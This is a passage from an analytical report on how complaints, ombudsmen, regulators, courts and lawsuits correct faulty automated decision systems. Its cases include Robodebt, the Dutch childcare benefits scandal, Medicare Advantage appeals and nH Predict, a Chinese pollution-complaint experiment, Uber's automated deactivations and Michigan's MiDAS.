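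A class action began on the day of the announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised the government that it was bound to lose on whether it had to repay the money. The government then agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each, and to cancel another A$1.751 billion in debts. The class action settled that November, on the day the trial was due to start, and the Federal Court of Australia (2021) approved the settlement the following June.

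A court is also a complaint channel, so a channel did end Robodebt. Unlike the tribunal, the Federal Court would have given a public ruling on whether the method was lawful. An organisation that wanted to challenge the whole scheme also backed the clients, and it had a second case when the government tried to dispose of the first. The 431 people who won at the tribunal had shown the same legal weakness, but the department could deal with them separately.

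### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters during the 2010s and demanded that they repay years of childcare benefit. It chose some claims for checks using a risk-scoring model, and one of the model's factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Parents who lacked documents for even a small part of their costs might have to repay the full benefit.

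Many Dutch parents appealed, but the country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Whereas Australian claimants often won without changing the system, Dutch parents often lost, and each ruling against them made the tax authority's position look stronger.

The National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, was more forthright than Glenn. His August 2017 report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"), examined the treatment of 232 families who had used one childminding agency. He found it disproportionately harsh and called for compensation. The families were still waiting for compensation when an official committee found in November 2019 that the authority had been biased against them.

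Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws helped show that the problem went far beyond one agency. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents and answers from ministers. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice and blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021, after promising €30,000 to each wronged parent.

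The Dutch Ombudsman's report gave critics of the tax authority an official finding to use, even though it covered few of the victims and could not force anyone to pay them. It did not shield the authority, which counts against the idea that an ombudsman without binding powers must end up protecting the institution. This suggests that the effect of such an office depends a good deal on whether it publishes its doubts.

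### Were the channels just weak?

Defenders of complaint channels reply that Robodebt exploited particular weaknesses that a government can repair. Glenn's office, for instance, already had the power to demand documents under threat of a penalty, but it only asked for them. The Australian Government accepted 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations in full or in principle. The table shows how four of the reforms might have affected Robodebt.

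| Weakness | Reform | Likely effect on Robodebt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tribunal's first tier did not publish its rulings | A new tribunal has replaced the old one. The Royal Commission recommended publishing first-tier benefit rulings with important legal conclusions | Lawyers could have used Carney's ruling in 2017, perhaps two years before the court cases |
| The Ombudsman relied on departments to find documents | A 2025 law lets the office search records itself, including remotely | It could have found the 2014 advice earlier, but its staff had already recognised the legal problem |
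| Officials misled the Ombudsman | The same law makes officials assist the office | It might have deterred some of them |
| Cabinet did not see the legal warning | New proposals must say whether they need a change in the law, with any legal advice attached | It might have stopped the scheme before the first letter |

Publishing the rulings would probably have helped most, because many people were already looking for a way to challenge the scheme. The Ombudsman's new powers address the deception better than Glenn's decision to leave out the doubts. Civil Liberties Australia similarly told the senators examining the bill that the changes were "piecemeal" and did not guarantee a tough Ombudsman or a department willing to change its mind. The legal scholar Matthew Groves replied that the bill was one part of a wider set of reforms, including the new tribunal.

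Unlike a complaint channel, the last reform in the table makes the government examine a scheme's legality before anybody has reason to complain, which is closer to what the sceptics want. The Royal Commission also recommended that the government consider giving some body the power to audit automated decisions. In March 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation of such decisions in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

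### Proof first, and a limit on errors

As an alternative, sceptics propose moving the burden of proof from the affected person to the operator. An agency would have to show that a system is lawful before using it, and suspend it if errors passed a set limit. Under this rule, the department could have run Robodebt only while it could show that the debts were correct, rather than until a successful court challenge.

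Requiring legal proof in advance can also become symbolic compliance. On the day Social Services asked its in-house lawyer about averaging, she emailed a colleague that "we can make an argument to support the position discussed". Clayton Utz and the Solicitor-General, both outside the department, concluded that averaging was not enough. The requirement would therefore need an opinion from an independent lawyer, preferably published so that others could challenge it.

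Enforcing a limit on errors requires a way to measure them. Suppose the limit is 5 percent, and each month an auditor picks 200 debts at random and checks them against payslips and bank records. The agency must suspend the system if 17 or more are wrong. If the true error rate is exactly 5 percent, chance alone will trigger a suspension in about 2 percent of months. If the rate is 10 percent, the first audit has about a four-in-five chance of triggering one, and at 20 percent a suspension is almost certain.

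The random sample matters because it includes people who never complain. A limit based on tribunal defeats would be cheaper, and Robodebt would surely have exceeded it. But a department could stay below such a limit by conceding strong cases before a hearing, as the department running Robodebt tried to do with Masterton.

The auditor must also decide what counts as an error. If the test is whether the system followed the department's own rules, nearly every averaged debt passes. Checking against payslips is slower, and some people no longer have them. The auditor would have to go to employers or banks, as staff did before Robodebt, and count a debt as an error if nobody can prove it.

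The harm from suspending a system depends on what the system does. Stopping a debt scheme mostly delays money the government might be owed, while stopping a system that approves benefits could leave people with nothing to live on. In that case the agency would need staff ready to take over, or would have to pay claims first and check them later.

A paused system would also have to pass a test before restarting. Human Services paused its online system in January 2017, but could restart it without anyone showing that debts based on averaged income reflected what people had actually earned.

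Switching a system off also does not return any money. Litigation secured the refunds that 381,000 people received, so an agency that suspended a faulty system would still need a way to find and repay the people it had already harmed.

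## Who complains and who stays silent

If most people harmed by a system complained, they would be fairly easy to find. Supporters of appeals tend to assume that complaints reveal serious errors, while critics think most serious errors are never discovered. Data from American health insurance can help test these views, because insurers have to report how many requests they deny and how many appeals succeed.

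### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the public health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. More than half of the people it covers have a Medicare Advantage plan, which a private insurer runs under contract with the government. These plans require prior authorisation for most types of expensive care, meaning the insurer must approve the care before it will pay. A patient waiting in hospital for a place in a nursing facility can hardly change insurers before moving there.

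Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 53 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them (7.7 percent) in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, up from 7.5 percent in 2019, and 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least partly. That makes about 380,000 successful appeals and about 3.6 million denials that nobody challenged.

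The figures for 2025 look quite different. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a denial rate of 12 percent and an overturn rate of 67 percent. They cover only non-urgent requests to six large insurers, and KFF weighted them by each insurer's number of members, not its number of requests. KFF's 2025 figures also leave out the share of denials appealed, so the latest figure for that share is from 2024.

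Appeals over nursing care succeed even more often. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) reviewed requests made to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients care they needed, and raised concerns about the denials that nobody appealed.

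| Requests | Denied | Share of denials appealed | Overturn rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% |

(Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires prior authorisation for only a few services.)

A high denial rate does not always come with a high overturn rate on appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 65 percent of requests for long-term care hospitals. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that they overturned only 36 percent of the denials that patients appealed.

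### The nH Predict lawsuit

UnitedHealth Group's naviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests. It denied 14 percent of them, while insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11 percent. Insurers overturned 97 percent of naviHealth's denials on appeal.

naviHealth also developed nH Predict, an algorithm that compares a patient with a database of six million others to predict how much care she will need. Several patients and the families of others are suing UnitedHealth over it in Minnesota. One of the patients was Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at the age of 91. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, recounts that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

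The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth let nH Predict override patients' own doctors, disciplined employees who did not follow its predictions, and counted on most patients not to appeal. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) replies that only a physician can deny coverage and that nH Predict is a tool for planning care. The court has not yet decided who is right.

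Two widely repeated figures from the complaint are misleading. The "90% error rate" for nH Predict is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, so it leaves out denials that patients didn't appeal. The claim that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal cites a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace insurance, not Medicare Advantage. In Medicare Advantage, 11.5 percent of denials are appealed, so nearly nine in ten go unchallenged.

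### Why the overturn rate does not reveal the error rate

Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, of which 10,000 are wrong. If 5 percent of the wrongly denied patients appeal and 80 percent of them win, appeals correct 400 errors and leave 9,600 standing. The overturn rate depends on how many rightly denied patients also appeal, assuming that they all lose:

| Wrong denials | Appeals by the wrongly denied | Appeals by the rightly denied | Successful appeals | Overturn rate | Errors left standing |
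| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 500 | 900 (1%) | 400 | 29% | 9,600 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0 | 400 | 80% | 9,600 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80% | 1,920 |

In the first two rows the error rate is 10 percent, but the overturn rate is 29 percent in one and 80 percent in the other. The overturn rate in the third row is also 80 percent, although the insurer makes only a fifth as many mistakes.

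In general, let *e* be the share of denials that are wrong, *a* the share of wrongly denied people who appeal, *b* the share of rightly denied people who appeal, and *w* the share of justified appeals that succeed. Then

overturn rate = *eaw* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*).

The denominator is the share of all denials that people appeal. Insurers publish this share and the overturn rate, which gives two equations for four unknowns.

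The real figures are consistent with an equally wide range of error rates. Patients appealed 18 percent of the nursing-facility denials and won 95 percent of those appeals, so insurers overturned about 17 percent of all such denials. Assuming the appeals were decided correctly, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 17 percent, if every unchallenged denial was right, to about 99 percent, if every unchallenged denial was wrong.

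Insurers also dispute that an overturned denial was a mistake. Their trade association, AHIP, objected that doctors' offices often add information during an appeal that was missing from the original request, according to *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings* from Becker's. Denying the incomplete request may well have been correct, but AHIP's explanation implies that some patients who did not appeal could have received care if someone had sent the missing information.

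### Why people stay silent

Few patients appeal, even though four in five appeals succeed. Some have no reason to appeal because they recover sooner than expected or their doctor finds another treatment. Others probably have weaker cases than the patients who do appeal. The rest have a good case but don't pursue it.

Some people don't know what there is to challenge. A Medicare patient at least knows that her insurer has denied her care, but the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth's employees refuse to share nH Predict's reports and call them proprietary. A job applicant rejected by a screening model may know even less. She may assume that somebody better got the job and, like Pepita Ceelie, cannot object to a score she has never heard of.

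The cost of complaining also keeps people quiet, especially when each person's loss is small. Suppose a delivery app underpays a courier by €4 for a trip, and complaining would take 20 minutes, in which she could earn €5. She would be €1 worse off for complaining, even if she were certain to get the €4 back. If the app makes the same mistake on 50,000 trips, it underpays couriers by €200,000, and none of them has a financial reason to complain.

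Medicare patients have much more at stake, but appealing is also much harder for them. An appeal can go through five stages, from the insurer to an independent review organisation and eventually to a judge and an appeals council. When the insurer stops paying partway through a stay, the patient has to leave the facility or pay for it herself. Many of these patients are old and recovering from a serious illness.

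Fear of retaliation is best documented among employees, such as the American workers in Dahl and Knepper's study. Couriers and drivers have a similar reason to be careful about complaining, because the company that hears their complaint also decides how much work they get. Some work around the software instead of complaining, as the food couriers in China did with their shortcuts.

The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case allege that when a patient wins an appeal, UnitedHealth immediately asks for updated medical records and starts the process again, a practice close to retaliation. If so, winning may extend care only briefly, and patients who expect this have less reason to appeal.

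Other people try to complain without success. In October 2026, 28 Belgian ombudsman services jointly warned that a growing number of people were getting stuck in rigid websites and chatbots, and often gave up asserting their rights. The Brussels Times' *'Trapped in AI loop'* (2026) reports that the services received over 117,000 questions and complaints in the previous year, nearly 10,000 more than the year before. Of these, 71,000 concerned consumer matters such as telecoms, banking and energy, and 36,000 public services.

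More people are reaching an ombudsman, but the increase doesn't measure how many give up first. Both numbers could rise if companies close their telephone lines. The number of complaints also depends on how easy they are to write, and Business AM's *AI-klachten overbelasten Belgische klanten- en ombudsdiensten* (2026) reports that AI-written complaints are overloading Belgian customer and ombudsman services. Companies would have to record unfinished complaints to measure how many people give up.

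### Who gets heard

People who complain are unlikely to be typical of the people a system harms. Dahl and Knepper's results suggest, for instance, that workers who can afford to lose their jobs are over-represented among those who report harassment.

Having somebody else who wants the appeal to succeed also helps. In Medicare the patient's doctor or hospital can appeal, and often has money at stake. For traditional Medicare in 2022, KFF found appeals against 19.6 percent of denials for ambulance transport but only 1.5 percent for certain medical equipment and supplies. Yet 63.9 percent of the equipment appeals succeeded, compared with 26.3 percent of the ambulance appeals. Perhaps ambulance companies, which lose a series of trips when Medicare denies a request, appeal even when their chances are poor.

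Differences between insurers are just as large. Patients appealed 1.6 percent of denials by Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, and 19.9 percent of denials by CVS. Appeals against Kaiser succeeded 51 percent of the time, the lowest rate of any insurer in the comparison, which suggests that its appeal rate was not low because only the strongest cases went forward. Kaiser may make fewer mistakes, or its doctors may be less willing to challenge it.

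Insurers denied 40 percent of nursing-home residents' requests for skilled nursing care, compared with 11 percent of everyone else's. The residents may have asked more often for care that Medicare does not cover. But many are too ill to fight an insurer by themselves, so appeals are a poor way to find out whether these denials are often wrong.

An operator that learns only from appeals tends to fix the problems of people who have help appealing. Pooling reports statistically does not by itself remove this bias.

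### Corrections that do not depend on the person

If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient having to ask. Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, has no such rule for its private plans, and neither do the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. In 2025 insurers overturned 67 percent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid plans and 43 percent in the marketplaces.

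KFF reports that the inspector general has suggested insurers may review a first appeal more carefully when they know an outsider will check the result. This is plausible, but the patients and services also differ, and UnitedHealth overturned 81 percent of appealed denials in its Medicaid plans without automatic outside review. Automatic review also starts only after somebody has appealed, so it doesn't help people who never do.

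Reviewing a random sample of denials includes patients who never appeal. In the first row of the worked example, patients appeal 1,400 denials and leave 98,600 unchallenged, and 9,500 of the unchallenged denials are wrong. If reviewers check a random 1,000 of these 98,600, they should find about 96 errors. They could then estimate the error rate among silent patients to within about two percentage points, with fewer reviews than the insurer already carries out for appeals.

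The sample directly corrects only 96 cases, fewer than the appeals do. Its main value is showing where to look for other errors. If 60 of the 96 errors have the same cause, such as the model misreading one hospital's records, the insurer can search for and reopen every denial with that cause.

The Robodebt refunds reached far more people than had won at the tribunal, because the same calculation had produced all the debts and the government could identify who had paid them. In Telangana, people whose food cards were cancelled had to apply to have the decision checked, and most never did. Many may not have been entitled to a card, but some probably never heard about the checks.

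Similar cases are harder to correct when each decision depends on a person's medical condition. An insurer can find every patient for whom nH Predict estimated a 14-day stay, but somebody would still have to read each file to see who needed longer.

A representative can also complain for people who have not complained themselves. The nH Predict lawsuit is a proposed class action for everyone who had benefits denied because of the algorithm, whether or not they appealed. UnitedHealth wanted the exchange of evidence to begin with only the named patients, but the court refused. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) also requires the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment, but allows it to withhold the source code, data and rules.

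Even if the patients win, the case might not show how many denials were wrong. The remaining claims are about UnitedHealth's contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The company could have broken that promise and still made the right decision in most cases.

The patients also want compensation for having paid too much for their insurance, according to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026). This compensation would cover people who never appealed. UnitedHealth is trying to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

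Representation is also slow. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to approve the class. Lokken had already died when the case began, and it should be ready for trial in December 2027, more than four years after it started.

### Counting the errors nobody reports

Reviewing a random sample of decisions could establish how many errors go unreported. In 2022 the inspector general published such a review, covering 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Its reviewers found that 13 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

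In 2019 patients appealed 7.5 percent of denials and won more than eight in ten of those appeals, so insurers overturned a little over 6 percent of all denials. If all the overturned denials had been errors of the kind the reviewers looked for, appeals would have corrected about half of the wrong denials. The true share is probably lower, because some patients won by adding documents that the insurer had not seen. Still, appeals may have corrected far more than the 4 percent in the worked example.

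A newer and larger sample could show whether this has changed as insurers use more AI. The reviewers should not know what the insurer decided. They should separately count denials that were wrong given the documents the insurer had, to measure how well the insurer decides, and denials that a missing document would have reversed, to measure how many patients go without care they qualify for.

Reviewers also need to know which service each request was for and who handled it. The agency that runs Medicare is testing collecting more detailed data in 2026 and expects to extend this to all plans in 2027. HHS OIG wants the agency to go further and regularly collect data on every request, including the name of any contractor, such as naviHealth, that handled it. The agency neither accepted nor rejected HHS OIG's other recommendations on nursing-facility denials, which included finding out why so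 many initial decisions are overturned on appeal.

An experiment could show why people stayed silent, which a sample cannot. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 denied patients and offers half of them, chosen at random, an adviser who handles the appeal. Without an adviser, 600 of the 5,000 patients appeal and 480 win. With one, 1,500 appeal and 840 win. The 900 extra appeals produce 360 extra wins, so about two in five of the patients who appealed only because they had an adviser had a case they could win with help. Judged only by the overturn rate, which falls from 80 to 56 percent, the extra appeals might look weak.

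## What makes an institution change after complaints

Even if every patient wrongly denied coverage appealed and won, the insurer could keep using the same model. Managers who don't know about a fault may change the model once they learn of it, but those who already know may act only when they face embarrassment or a penalty. In most cases, we can't tell whether information, embarrassment or a penalty caused a change, because a complaint that reaches the newspapers usually also contains new facts, and a lawsuit often follows.

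### An experiment with polluting factories

The best evidence comes from complaints about pollution. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) reports a nationwide experiment in China, where the government makes major polluters install sensors that record their emissions every hour. The system covered 24,620 firms in January 2020. Anyone can check the readings online against the legal limit, yet more than 33 percent of the firms broke a limit in 2019.

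The researchers divided the firms at random and took no action against one seventh of them. For five sevenths, a volunteer complained privately whenever a firm broke a limit, either to the local regulator (by direct message, website or hotline) or to the firm by telephone. For the remaining seventh, the volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and tagged the regulator's account. The private and public complaints used much the same wording.

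Graduate students who didn't know which group a firm was in first checked each violation to remove false alarms, such as high readings after production had stopped. From May to December 2020 they confirmed 5,366 violations, and the volunteers filed 2,941 complaints.

| Group | Chance of a violation on a given day | Days in violation per year, for the average firm | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
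| No complaints | 0.94% | 3.4 | |
| Private complaints | 0.71% | 2.6 | −24% |
| Public complaints | 0.36% | 1.3 | −62% |

Public complaints also reduced the concentration of sulphur dioxide in firms' air emissions by 12.2 percent and a standard measure of water pollution by 3.7 percent. Private complaints had no clear effect on either. Few studies of complaints count violations afterwards, and this one could also count them at firms nobody had complained about.

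The researchers found no clear sign that complaints about some factories drew inspectors away from others. They assigned 95 percent of firms to receive complaints in some cities and 70 percent in others. If inspectors had only moved around, firms without complaints should have broken the limits more often in the 95 percent cities, but no such increase was detectable. The air in those cities contained about 3.5 percent less sulphur dioxide, although the evidence for this difference is weak.

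### What the regulators responded to

The regulators already had the emissions data, so all they learned from the complaints was that somebody objected to the pollution. Local officials told the researchers that politicians expect them not to hold back production, which means going easy on important firms, but that a protest over pollution could end an official's career.

If officials feared protest, a complaint that more people had noticed should have worried them more. So the researchers paid a company to add about ten likes and shares to a random half of the Weibo posts. Regulators replied to 15.5 percent of the ordinary posts, and the extra attention raised this by about 6 percentage points. It also doubled the average length of the replies and increased on-site investigations by nearly 65 percent.

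In half of the private Weibo messages, volunteers threatened to go to a higher level of government if the regulator did not resolve the problem. This made no detectable difference to the response. Threatening to contact newspapers also made no detectable difference, though the estimate of that effect was less precise.

The publicity probably did not work through pressure from customers either. Firms that sell finished goods have more reason to care about their public image than firms that sell parts and materials, but they did not clearly respond more. As far as Buntaine and colleagues could tell, a phone call to the firm worked about as well as a private complaint to the regulator. But every firm knew that a regulator was watching its readings, so this does not show that a firm without a regulator would respond to a call.

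The penalty added to Clark and colleagues' game works only if it depends on what the institution does, and these results are consistent with that. A firm could expect another complaint, and perhaps an inspection, only if it broke the limit again.

Complying was also cheap. Almost all the large polluters the researchers visited already owned the necessary equipment and sometimes switched it off to save energy. Many of the firms that cleaned up after public complaints cut their pollution to below 40 percent of the limit, as one would expect if they had simply turned the equipment back on.

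### From factories to AI models

A volunteer in China could file a complaint in under five minutes because the sensor had recorded the violation and the law had set the limit. An AI operator's mistakes seldom appear on a public website by the next morning. A claimant who writes that a model has misjudged her usually has no measurement or agreed limit to cite, so the agency can reply that she is wrong.

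Everybody in the experiment already had the information, so it could not explain the difference between the groups, and the experiment does not show that information is unimportant. For AI models, somebody would first have to produce it, for example by checking a random sample of decisions. The students had to check even the Chinese sensor data, and they accepted fewer than half of the 12,596 apparent violations in it.

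Some complaints also attract public attention more easily than others. Everyone near a dirty factory breathes the same air, but neighbours may not sympathise with somebody accused of benefit fraud. The ten likes and shares could also be bought. A regulator who relies on likes and shares will investigate whatever a well-funded campaign promotes, which may not be what harms the most people.

The effect of making every complaint public is also uncertain. Only a seventh of the firms in the experiment faced public complaints, so each post competed with few others for attention. An official with a thousand such posts to read might ignore one with ten likes. Inspectors in China also seem to have had spare capacity, since Buntaine and colleagues attribute the weak enforcement mainly to a lack of public pressure. But an ombudsman's office with 75 staff could probably not take on many more cases without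 dropping others.

Finally, local officials in China were risking their careers to save somebody else money on electricity, whereas the government deciding whether to continue Robodebt had been counting on the savings. Robodebt went on for almost three more years despite plenty of publicity. Publicity should work best where the people it embarrasses gain little from the fault and can fix it cheaply. Restoring a human check before an app suspends a courier may be that kind of fix, unlike ending a debt scheme that a budget depends on.

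### Uber and the 171 drivers

Uber's European drivers complained to a regulator that could impose a large fine. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group acting for more than 170 drivers, filed the complaint with CNIL, the French data protection authority, in 2020 and added to it in 2021. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

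The complaint against Uber came from 171 drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. They objected to several practices, including software that cut them off from the app. The software suspended accounts when it flagged possible fraud, such as an unnecessary detour to raise the fare. Low customer ratings could lead to a temporary deactivation and, if they persisted, a permanent one. The Dutch authority found that no human took part in these decisions from 2018 to 2022, which broke the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. In August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000.

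Uber rejects much of this. The company told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud.

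Uber told Just Auto that the Dutch authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that humans now review such decisions and drivers can appeal. The authority agrees that the violations have stopped. Its findings end in 2022, which suggests that the practice changed around then, after the complaint but about four years before the fine.

So the fine cannot have caused the change, although the prospect of one might have. Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million* dates to April 2021 the start of a Dutch investigation, based on the same complaint, into transfers of drivers' data to the United States. Uber presumably knew from then on that a regulator had the drivers' complaint. But companies rewrite software for many reasons, and neither Uber's statement nor the official summary of the decision explains why Uber ended this practice.

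About six years passed between the complaint and the fine for automated deactivations. The same complaint led to two smaller, earlier fines: €10 million in December 2023 for not informing drivers properly, and €290 million in July 2024 for the data transfers. Uber is contesting both and has also appealed against the latest fine. Euronews reported at the time that an appeal suspended the 2024 fine until a final decision, so Uber has probably not had to pay the latest one yet either.

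A delay like this weakens a penalty less than one might expect. If a company discounts future losses by 10 percent a year, a fine of €825 million due in six years counts as much as €466 million today. If the company also thinks it has only a one in ten chance of ever paying, the figure drops to €47 million. Doubt about whether the fine will ever be paid therefore weakens the penalty far more than the delay does. Even €47 million, though, would pay for many people to review suspended accounts.

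Rijo (2026) calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the Dutch authority fined Uber about 1.85 percent of its worldwide turnover. The maximum was 4 percent. None of the fine compensates the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped them seek data about the decisions, is preparing a class action for compensation from Uber.

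In September 2026, drivers also launched a European class action over Uber's pay-setting algorithm, which the fine did not cover. They claim that the algorithm breaks privacy law and has pushed down their earnings (Booth, 2026, *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*).

### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system, MiDAS, to decide automatically whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. The agency was short of money. It had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor had found that the agency had not collected fraud penalties for over three years (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

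MiDAS produced about 50,000 fraud findings against some 40,000 people in less than two years. The agency took money from wages and tax refunds, and some of the accused lost their homes or went bankrupt. When claimants challenged the findings, their lawyers discovered that the state had no evidence of fraud.

The state later acknowledged that 93 percent of the findings no human had reviewed were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. That figure applies only to those findings, though people often quote it as the error rate for all 50,000. By early 2017 the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of the 50,000 were false and was still checking the rest.

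The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after public criticism and in the year when claimants began suing. As with Uber, the practice had already ended when the agency settled a federal lawsuit in early 2017, brought by several claimants, a car workers' union and the Sugar Law Center, a legal charity. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the settlement as codifying reforms it had already made. Trained staff would review every potential fraud case, and the agency would send its findings by post as well as email.

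A written settlement still has value, because a later director cannot quietly drop the reforms to save money. The state was also reviewing the old findings, including those against people who had never complained. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers expected more than 35,000 people to have a fraud finding reversed, and many of them to get a refund.

Grant Bauserman and others began a second lawsuit in 2015, seeking compensation for the harm the accusations had done to people's lives. In October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, as the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) records. Around 3,000 people shared the money, an average of less than $6,700 each before any legal fees.

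That is about one in thirteen of the people MiDAS had accused. A 2019 Michigan Supreme Court decision had reduced the number who qualified, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). The judge congratulated the lawyers on "a 100 percent settlement or better" for those they could represent, as quoted in MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). Most of the others could hope for a refund of what the agency had taken, but a refund does little to make up for larger losses, such as a house.

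The agency was soon sued again, in a class action covering people from whom it had collected money while they were appealing, including some whose appeals it had never processed or had deleted, according to Claim Depot's *State of Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency $55M Settlement for Improper Collection Claims*. This time, the court ordered the agency to stop collecting before the case was over. The order applied to claims from March 2020 onwards where a worker might have appealed, as the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) explains. The agency agreed to pay $55 million without admitting liability.

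In 2017 the agency had promised to keep delaying collection while people appealed fraud findings. The later lawsuit concerned overpayments more broadly, so the agency did not necessarily break that promise. But although it had reformed how it accused people of fraud, its complaint channel still lost people's appeals.

### Comparing the channels

The delays in this table come from particular cases and are not averages.

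| Channel | Who can start it | Power to compel | Publicity | Typical delay | Best evidence of institutional change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complaint to the operator, or human review | The affected person | None, unless a law gives a right to correction | Private | Days or weeks | Telephone calls to firms in Buntaine and colleagues' experiment, though a regulator was also watching |
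| Grievance mechanism | Affected people, often with a charity's help | Usually none over general rules | Some publish findings | Varies widely | 176 promises by development banks to change their procedures |
| Ombudsman | The affected person, sometimes the ombudsman | Recommends only | Public reports | 7 and 16 months in two EU cases | Toronto's new framework after one resident's case; elsewhere, mostly implementation rates |
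| Regulator | Anyone, or the regulator | Fines and orders | Usually announces penalties | Weeks in China, six years for Uber | The Chinese experiment |
| Court | Somebody with a legal claim, usually with a lawyer | Binding orders | Public rulings | Under a year for Robodebt's second test case, nearly nine for compensation in Michigan | The end of income averaging in Robodebt; Michigan's 2017 settlement |
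| Public campaign | Anyone | None | High | About a week for GPT-4o, years for Robodebt | Public complaints in the Chinese experiment, which still went through a regulator |
| Pooled reports | Whoever collects them | None | Depends on the collector | Months in the test on vaccine reports | Drivers' pay data that influenced legislation |

Only the Chinese experiment made controlled comparisons. It compared complaining with not complaining, public complaints with private ones, and private complaints to a regulator with private complaints to a firm. The evidence on ombudsmen, courts, grievance mechanisms and pooled reports consists of individual cases, interviews, and counts of promises or recommendations. None of it compares institutions that faced one of these channels with similar institutions that did not, or compares the channels with each other under the same conditions.

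Success rates don't show which channel is most effective, because the channels receive different cases. Suppose 80 of 100 operators correct a faulty rule as soon as somebody points it out, and the other 20 are taken to court, where judges make 10 of them change it. Internal complaints then succeed 80 percent of the time and lawsuits 50 percent, but the lawsuits involved only operators that had already refused to correct the rule.

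### The missing experiments

A new experiment could test the effects of information, publicity and penalties separately. Researchers would need several hundred employers or cities that each run their own scoring model. Using different offices of one agency would not work, because headquarters might respond to a complaint about one office by changing the model everywhere, including in the comparison group's offices.

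Auditors would first check a random sample of every operator's decisions, to stand in for the sensors. They would then write to each operator and vary three things at random:

- Half the letters explain exactly what is going wrong, and half state only that people are unhappy with the decisions.
- Half are public and half are private.
- Half warn that a regulator will impose a fine if the next audit finds too many errors.

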